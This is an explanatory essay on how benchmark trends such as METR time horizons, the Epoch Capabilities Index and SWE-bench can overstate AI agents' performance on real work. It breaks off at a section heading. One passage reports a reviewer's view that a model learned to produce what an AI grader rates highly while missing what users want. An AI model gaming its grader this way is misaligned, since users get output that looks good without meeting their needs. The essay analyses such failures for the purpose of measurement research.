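# Why AI benchmark trends can overstate how agents perform on tasks people find easy

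## What the trend lines show and where agents still fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Scores on the best-known benchmarks have climbed steeply since 2023. Many predictions about when AI systems will take over a given kind of work now rest on trend lines, which forecasters make by fitting a curve to the best scores over time and extending it. Yet systems with very high scores still fail at tasks most people would call routine. Common examples include getting lost in a Pokémon game and forgetting a school pick-up, though newer models have overcome several of the failures that were well known in 2025.

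Two results from November 2026 show how benchmark gains can differ from performance on real work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new high on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, scoring 5.2 points above its predecessor. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which hold the top two places in Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

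An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or game controls. The model only produces output such as text and commands. The software around it, the harness (some researchers say "scaffold"), passes those commands to the tools, returns the results, stores notes and supplies standing instructions. A score on an agent benchmark therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and it can change even if only the harness changes.

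### Three steep curves

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from several dozen benchmarks into a single score per model. Its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, which puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. A month later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it as tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The two newer models in Hong's trial have since moved to the top of the index.

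Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than it did before. It calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, it takes about seventeen months to go from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to GPT-5's.

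A second series measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The standard figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, updates as it tests new models, mostly on software tasks. The 50 percent horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. The horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

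METR published that last point with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The top of the curve is therefore a lower bound, and forecasters who draw a trend line through it as if it were an ordinary measurement are guessing. METR's tasks come with little background, so a 16-hour horizon resembles what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in 16 hours. People misread it as two days of an experienced employee's work, or as the time an agent can work unattended.

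ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the spring of 2025, leading models solved about 3 percent of the puzzles. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. The designers had picked puzzles that ordinary people could solve and models could not, and the human advantage lasted about a year and a half. This is evidence against the view that machines will stay bad at whatever people find easy.

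These curves have different shapes, which matters to anyone who extrapolates from them. The ECI has lately risen linearly, while the time horizon has risen exponentially. ARC-AGI-2 scores are now so close to the 100 percent ceiling that the benchmark can register little further progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark builders often calibrate their tests against what earlier models could do, not against human performance. A steep rise on such a test, such as from 3 to 95 percent, is a large improvement over older models, but it doesn't show how much of a human job either score represents.

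### Moravec's paradox and the effect of training

Long before language models, the tasks that were hard for machines differed from those that were hard for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

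Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined the brain's machinery for seeing, grasping and moving about over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is a recent acquisition, and it feels hard because people do it slowly and with many mistakes. An engineer therefore has much more refinement to match when reproducing vision than when reproducing checkers or algebra. On this account, the effort a person feels is a poor guide to how much machinery a task needs.

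It is unclear how far Moravec's paradox applies to agents that use computers. Moravec was writing about perception and movement, and losing track of an errand is a different kind of failure. Extending his claim to keeping track of plans and other people's intentions, on the grounds that these are also ancient skills, goes beyond the cases he gave. It is also easy to overestimate how often the paradox holds, because people rarely remark on the many tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both.

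For language models, a more direct explanation is how developers train them. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, so it absorbs what people have written down. People write down proofs, programs and legal arguments, but seldom how they noticed that a colleague was annoyed or why they set out ten minutes early. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, observed in the 1980s that people have the least insight into what their minds do best, and if nobody can describe a process, little about it will appear in text.

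In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. This works best where a reliable check exists, such as the final number in a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a piece of code. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) described the progress of reasoning models as most striking in those domains. The leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from experts in over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 percent to about 25 percent within that year. In Journal du Net's comparison from the following autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent with tools.

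Automatic scoring, meaning grading by a program, also makes a benchmark cheap to run. Developers can therefore most easily train models on largely the same tasks that researchers can most easily test them on, so a gap between scores and ordinary usefulness can develop without anybody cheating. The timing of the ECI's acceleration fits this account, since Epoch notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. But timing is weak evidence about causes, and better training could also have made the models more capable in general.

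Developers can try to widen the range of checkable tasks by having a second model grade work that has no single right answer. The model being trained may then learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, able to solve extremely hard problems, and bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgment of a new release, not a measurement, but it fits what we would expect if training rewarded high ratings from the grader.

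### Three readings of the gap

People who accept these facts still disagree about what the gap is. Some think the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Waldek Mastykarz, a developer advocate, argues this about coding benchmarks in Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026). Public benchmarks draw on well-known open-source projects, which overlap with the public code that models train on. Model developers also study what makes the benchmark tasks hard and adjust training accordingly. The benchmark's harness is usually a clean environment with one repository and one issue, while a working programmer's setup has private libraries, house rules and a dozen extensions competing for the model's attention. Mastykarz concludes that scores improve faster than results at work.

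Mastykarz claims that agents' real performance is lower than benchmarks suggest and also improves more slowly, which would make the benchmarks more misleading every year, but gives no data for the slower improvement. METR's evidence supports the more modest claim that real performance is lower. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially under holistic review, in which a person judges the work as a whole.

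Others attribute these failures to the models, which they think lack some ability that the easy tasks require. In October 2025, Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work* reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had named long-term memory and the ability to keep learning from experience as what is missing. Some later evidence supports this view. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and the results suggested that they struggle to do so.

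By November 2026 the list of missing abilities had changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls the newest systems "Jagged AGI", meaning that they are close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer but well behind people in some areas. He says that these weaknesses are no longer simple errors. He asked one of these models to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but dreary, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model made each correction in minutes, but it had noticed none of the problems itself. Mollick is not sure whether to blame the model's taste, a weakness in its abilities or his own instructions. His uncertainty shows why it is hard to explain failures by a missing ability such as "judgment", which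 can be stretched to cover whatever agents currently get wrong. Memory is a better candidate because researchers can test for it.

The remaining view is that progress on ordinary tasks follows the same curve with a delay. METR leans this way, having found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with different absolute time horizons. Hong, Burnham and Bye also lean this way and expect models to become acceptable at one task after another. They report that models had already done so on one basic chart-making task, which Epoch now partly automates.

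Suppose that horizons on ordinary work double as fast as METR's, once every *d* months, but are *k* times shorter at any given date. Agents would then reach each horizon on ordinary work *d* × log₂ *k* months later. With a doubling time of four and a half months, they would be 18 months behind if horizons were 16 times shorter, and almost four years behind if they were 1,000 times shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so some would lag by years even under the optimistic assumption that they all double equally fast.

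### What would tell the readings apart

More than one of these views can be true of the same failure. For example, a benchmark may leave out long-term memory, and the model may also lack it. But the views differ on what will happen as models improve. If Mastykarz is right, results on ordinary work will rise with each generation but fall further behind benchmark scores. If an ability is missing, results on the tasks that depend on it should stay flat, however high other scores go, then jump once somebody supplies the ability. If there is only a delay, results on ordinary work should follow a curve parallel to the benchmark's, some months or years behind.

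Telling these patterns apart requires testing successive models on the same ordinary tasks with the same graders. One of the few benchmarks to do this is the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators judge whether an agent's freelance work would satisfy a paying client. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects to that standard when the benchmark was released in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This increase, reported by Hendrycks's own organisation, is evidence against a flat trend. But the newer models also had better harnesses, which account for some of the increase.

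Changing an agent's harness can help show whether a failure comes from the model. If an agent stops forgetting appointments once someone adds a file for notes, the harness was at least part of the problem. If it has the notes and still repeats last week's mistake, there is much stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Games give mixed evidence. In the spring of 2026, the leading models could barely beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the leading models were winning more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan through a long game. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about learning from experience, because players have published years of strategy advice for the game, and models may have learned much of it in training.

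The choice of tasks can also determine the result in advance. Epoch removed the chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That is sensible if the aim is to find out what staff still have to do themselves, but the average over the remaining tasks then leaves out a success and understates progress. Everyday lists of "things AI still can't do" have the same flaw, only worse, because people strike off each item once a model manages it and only the failures remain.

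## Which tasks enter a benchmark and which stay out

METR's time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes and how long people take to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and described both in unusual detail. The paper and METR's later checks show what kinds of work the measure covers.

### How METR builds a time horizon

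METR's original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all related to software and all scored by a program. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. They included looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

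METR then timed skilled people doing the tasks. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average, and gave them the same tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (for two attempts, the square root of the product of their times), which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks with no successful timed attempt, METR's researchers estimated the length.

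METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, an attempt succeeds only if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In a form equivalent to the one Kwa and colleagues use, it is

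*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR adjusts *h* and β separately for each model until the curve matches its results as closely as possible. A larger β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half whatever β is, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20 percent at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4, as the tasks become 16 times longer, so β is 1. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its odds are even, which is the midpoint between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The same curve predicts 98 percent success on one-minute tasks and 11 percent on eight-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the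 best model in the original study, had almost exactly this curve, with a horizon of 59 minutes and 80 percent success at about 15 minutes.

A 50 percent success rate at a given task length can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of a given length are in the suite.

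In March, METR (2026) tested how much its results depend on such choices. By then the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR concluded that the selection of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the difference came from a handful of RE-Bench optimisation problems that the model did especially well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

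*How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks in the original suite that are between two and four hours long. Most of them come from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests.

The growth rate has been steadier than the time horizons of individual models. When METR (2026) moved to the larger task suite in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. However, METR reused the old scores for the earliest models, which weakens this check.

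### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks differ from real work. The agent never deals with other agents, seldom rations a limited resource, and rarely fails because of a single mistake. Its surroundings change little unless it acts. To find out whether such differences matter, they defined 16 "messiness factors" and gave each task, except the seconds-long ones, a point for every factor it had. The table groups the factors by the kind of difficulty they add.

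| Source of difficulty | Messiness factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and limits | A resource that runs out; a state that is hard to reset; mistakes that cannot be undone | The agent has a fixed number of guesses, and each one counts against its score |
| A changing or hostile setting | Surroundings that change by themselves; effects that are hard to trace to a cause; opponents that exploit weak play; coordination in real time | A computer network slows down at random while the agent is trying to speed it up |
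| Unclear success | Scoring that is not fully automatic; scoring rules that are not fully stated; unstated requirements for a useful result; no ready means of checking an answer | A small language model meets every stated target but takes a minute to produce each word fragment |
| Demands of the work | A real-life source; a novel situation; a need to seek out information; a need for the agent to modify its own tools or code; a need for it to improve its general abilities | The agent has to probe an unfamiliar system to learn how it behaves |

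The average task in the suite had 3.2 of the 16 messiness factors, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would involve nine to 15, more than any task in the suite.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Each additional messiness factor lowered success by roughly 8 percent, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, that no model in the study succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half. Models did better on the cleaner half. The best model completed about half of the whole suite, but that figure includes the seconds-long tasks, which have no messiness score.

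The two halves improved at similar rates. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and the end of the data, which is May 2025 according to the paper's text but 2024 according to its chart caption. This is evidence that real performance is lower than the benchmark suggests (a level gap), but not that it also improves more slowly (a slope gap).

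Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been the one for the messier half of its tasks. METR says the messiness factors capture differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones, which implies that the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do. This is a good objection to the claim that a one-hour horizon means a model can do half of an engineer's one-hour jobs.

The case is weaker as a claim about the true figure. Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so some of the low score reflects length. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors they expected to give models trouble, and they acknowledge that this biases the measure against the models of the time. But no task has more than eight of the factors, so even the messier half could make agents look better than they would at a typical job. A headline figure based on the messier half would have shown much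 the same growth.

A small experiment by METR shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for an agent. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, scrambled the file and folder names, and removed the relevant report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, up from 34 percent. With the original question, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. When it had no name to search for, it looked more widely.

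### What an eight-hour task means

METR's timings come from people who are new to the task. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues drew six real tasks from five issues in one of METR's own code repositories. They compared the staff who maintain the repository with hired contractors. Both groups attempted four of the six tasks.

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One error that a maintainer fixed in 5 minutes took a contractor 81 minutes. A harder issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

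The researchers also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the six issues. The models' success rates were close to the fitted curves' predictions based on the contractors' times, and well below the predictions based on the maintainers' times. The easiest issue for the maintainers was to add simple comments to ten files. It took them less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. The contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase.

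If the ratio from METR's repository held for an "eight-hour task" in the suite, a maintainer would finish it in 27 to 96 minutes. That estimate is probably too low, because METR designed its benchmark tasks, unlike its repository issues, to need little background. Four small issues are also weak evidence for any ratio. People who attempted METR's five-to-15-minute tasks spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, and that overhead should take up a smaller share of longer tasks.

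*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiment. It argues that METR is timing the wrong people, because most software development depends on knowledge that people build up over time. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the distinction could matter less at longer horizons. New employees start to be useful after about a month, so a model that could handle a month-long task might learn a project as they do. But no task in the suite tests this, and the weak results on learning from experience in Epoch's board-game benchmark give reason to doubt it.

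Witkin has other reasons for thinking the timings are too long. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful timings per task. It also paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR offered bonuses for speed, but one went only to the fastest person on each task.

If every recorded time were too long by the same factor, correcting the times would shrink all horizons by that factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't uniform, because specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the recorded times are twice the true time for a ten-minute task and eight times the true time for a 16-hour task. The horizon would appear to grow 96-fold, from ten minutes to 16 hours, when it had really grown 24-fold, from five minutes to two hours. A measured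 doubling time of seven months would really be about ten months, a slope gap caused entirely by timing errors.

The repository experiment did not show that pattern. The contractors took 14 to 18 times as long on the five-minute issues but less than six times as long on the 20-minute one. However, one longer issue is too little evidence to tell whether the pattern holds. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the main researchers at METR acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in the lengths assigned to them could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated in 2025. The researcher argues that such errors would affect the long-run trend less, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, and over that range even errors that grow with length would change the doubling time only a little.

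Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify in the main part of the original suite, 11 had public solutions. METR's later comparison of public and private tasks suggests that the effect is usually small. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent, sometimes upwards, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception.

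### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores. The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Software was therefore not unusual among intellectual tasks.

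Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the other domains. They were measured on two benchmarks, OSWorld, in which agents operate ordinary programs from images of the screen, and WebArena, which tests them on websites. If 100 minutes is typical of the other domains, agents that used a computer as people do had horizons of one to two and a half minutes in the spring of 2025. This is plausible because the tasks were short. Epoch AI reports that people took a median of about 112 seconds per OSWorld task and got about 73 percent right, at a time when the best systems scored a little over 40 percent.

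These horizons were growing about as fast as the others but were about two years behind. The cause of the delay is less clear. OSWorld's developers had traced 75 percent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so an agent could understand a task and still fail it. METR notes that clicking might not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying structure of the page. The horizon estimate for OSWorld is also rough, because METR had only overall scores and borrowed the value of β from its software tasks.

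Self-driving is the study's best evidence for a difference in rates of improvement. Using a different method, METR estimated that Tesla's system was doubling its performance only about every 20 months, which is five times as long as a system that doubles every four months. Progress was still consistent with exponential growth in all the domains METR examined.

A time horizon means little for some kinds of work, because tasks that take people longer are not much harder for models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline to 50 percent gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video need not involve more steps. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price was not significantly related to whether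 o1 could do it. METR had expected a relationship, since price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and it has not found an explanation.

The January 2026 note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Even the bottom of that interval is more than 50 times the coffee figure. But the two figures are for different models, and the note doesn't explain how anyone measured the coffee horizon, so the comparison is better treated as an illustration than as a data point.

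Some readers of Witkin's essay answered that similar trends in so many domains make METR's result more credible. Witkin replied in Transformer that the other benchmarks share many of the same faults, so they can't serve as independent checks. METR partly concedes this in its study. The benchmarks share a bias towards work that's easy to score and train on, and researchers may prefer to build them in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly absent from the benchmarks METR used.

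### How other benchmarks choose their tasks

METR's suite is one of many that leave out most real work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts judged the benchmarks' construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the review's percentages are approximate.

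Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41 percent relied at least partly on artificial tasks, such as reading invented conversations and answering questions about what the speakers believe. About 12 percent of the benchmarks drew all their tasks from data that was easy to obtain, and another 27 percent drew some of their tasks from such data.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. AIME is a mathematics contest that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do on the same kind of problem with larger numbers. The questions and scoring are sound, but it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general.

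Only 53 percent of the reviewed papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Sixteen percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models, and about a third compared models with people. METR does all of these things, so its time horizon is better supported than most scores in announcements of new models. But the review covers papers up to 2024, and many of today's agent benchmarks are newer.

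Calibrating tests against existing models also affects which tasks get in. Kwa and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that the best models could already answer. This makes models look worse compared with people than a random sample of questions would. METR selects tasks in a milder version of this way. According to the January note, it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years. Scores on such a benchmark start low and, if its builders guess well, rise quickly. Tasks that models mastered long ago or won't manage for a decade are less likely to get in. This may well make progress look faster than it is across work as a whole, although none of these studies has measured the effect.

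Making benchmark tasks more realistic is hard. According to the January note, developers can train on any task a program can grade, so a gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate real performance would need tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks. A small nonprofit building one would be competing with companies that spend far more on such tasks.

### What a time horizon implies about a job

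METR did not comment before Transformer published Witkin's essay, but it has explained elsewhere that a time horizon does not measure how much of a job a model can do. On its website, METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no program can score. In its January note, METR adds that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand every shorter task to a model.

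Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work a model can take over. A better model may need help half as often but with more complicated problems, and five interruptions of 12 minutes take as much of a supervisor's time as ten of six minutes. To estimate saved labour from a horizon, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. METR's benchmark does not measure any of this, because no person takes part once the agent has started.

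Some of METR's own publicity encouraged the broader reading. Kwa and colleagues made their forecast about software work conditional on their results carrying over to real tasks. The summary that Witkin quotes from METR's website omits this condition and predicts that agents will complete "a large fraction of software tasks" that now take people days or weeks. The more cautious January note reaffirms the long-run trend on software and research tasks, a doubling every six to seven months, but treats any particular model's horizon as much less important.

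## Code that passes the tests and code that people can use

Most coding benchmarks score an agent's code automatically, usually by running tests on it. Software projects apply a broader standard. Someone who wants to change a project submits new code (a patch) in a pull request, and a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the project. Code can pass every test and still fail this review.

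### A patch that passed every test

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compares the two kinds of grading on the same patches. One patch was for stdlib, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code. The task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. This is tricky because a computer may store one visible symbol, such as a family emoji, as several units. The maintainers had written 26 tests for their own version, covering empty text, Hindi and Chinese, emoji with different skin tones, and positions counted from the end.

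Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, wrote a function that passed all 26 tests without having seen them. METR considered the tests very thorough and the function equivalent to the maintainers' version. The patch still failed METR's review on four of five criteria. The agent hadn't written adequate tests of its own, the documentation fell short of the project's standard, the formatting broke the project's rules, and the code was needlessly long. The maintainers' version used the library's existing function for counting visible characters, but the agent wrote its own. The agent also added redundant input checks and a special case for a count of zero, although its count was always at least one.

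None of these faults affects what the function returns, so no test of the function could reveal them. They matter to the library's maintainers, who would, for example, have to keep two pieces of counting code consistent. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the patch mergeable.

Tests can also leave some behaviour unspecified. In another stdlib task, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the maintainers' function returned nothing. Both versions passed because neither the instructions nor the tests specified what the function should return.

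### METR's 18 tasks

METR took 15 tasks from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours. About 38 percent of the agent's attempts passed the maintainers' tests (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 57 percent). METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 patches passed the tests, but none of the 15 could be merged without changes.

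| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 | 7 |

Every patch had at least three of the five faults. Apart from errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Passing therefore seems to be a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work, although four patches is a very small sample.

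METR estimated that the patches needed an average of 42 minutes of repair. Those that passed the tests needed 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an average task. METR's staff, who had not written the original code, made these estimates by comparing each patch with the maintainers' version, and METR calls them very rough. None of the four passing patches was usable as it stood, but by these estimates most of the work on them was probably done, which a yes-or-no review would not show.

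The tasks were not unusually hard for the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own suite, so a 38 percent pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to the expected rate. The grading method accounts for most of the difference between 38 percent and zero.

This study is now mainly of historical interest. The agent used an early-2025 model and had no examples of what these projects require. METR thought such examples might have closed some of the gap. Both projects are large and mature, with strict rules that a small company's internal tool might not need.

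### What maintainers accept

METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and each problem has tests based on a human developer's fix. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects judged 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. It asked them to review as usual but to ignore missing tests, an exception that favoured the agents.

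The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68 percent, even though the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores still averaged 24 points below the automatic scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

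Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were only badly written. The proportions changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. So models were getting better at things the tests do not check, though GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

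This is strong evidence that the maintainers' scores are lower than the automatic ones, but weak evidence that they are rising more slowly. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference. On patches for scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

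METR also converted both sets of scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about eight minutes by the maintainers' decisions. If both horizons doubled every four and a half months, the second would be about a year behind the first. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range.

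The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after the first review. The study therefore measures first drafts, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so the study does not measure the gap for models of late 2026.

### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic scoring can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent).

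In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow: they required a detail that was not in the problem. One problem asked for a diagram tool to display type information. Its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a correct solution with any other name caused an error before the tests could begin. In another 26, the tests were too wide. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two.

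Such tests lower scores because they reject correct solutions. The 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the easier problems. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model could fairly score at most about 84 percent. The leading score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI had wondered whether this slow progress was due to the models or the benchmark.

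METR's maintainers had found far fewer wrongful rejections. They looked at failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of the problems. The two results are compatible because a faulty test doesn't reject every correct patch, and a non-random sample of 27 problems is too small to rule out a much higher rate.

### Problems that models have already seen

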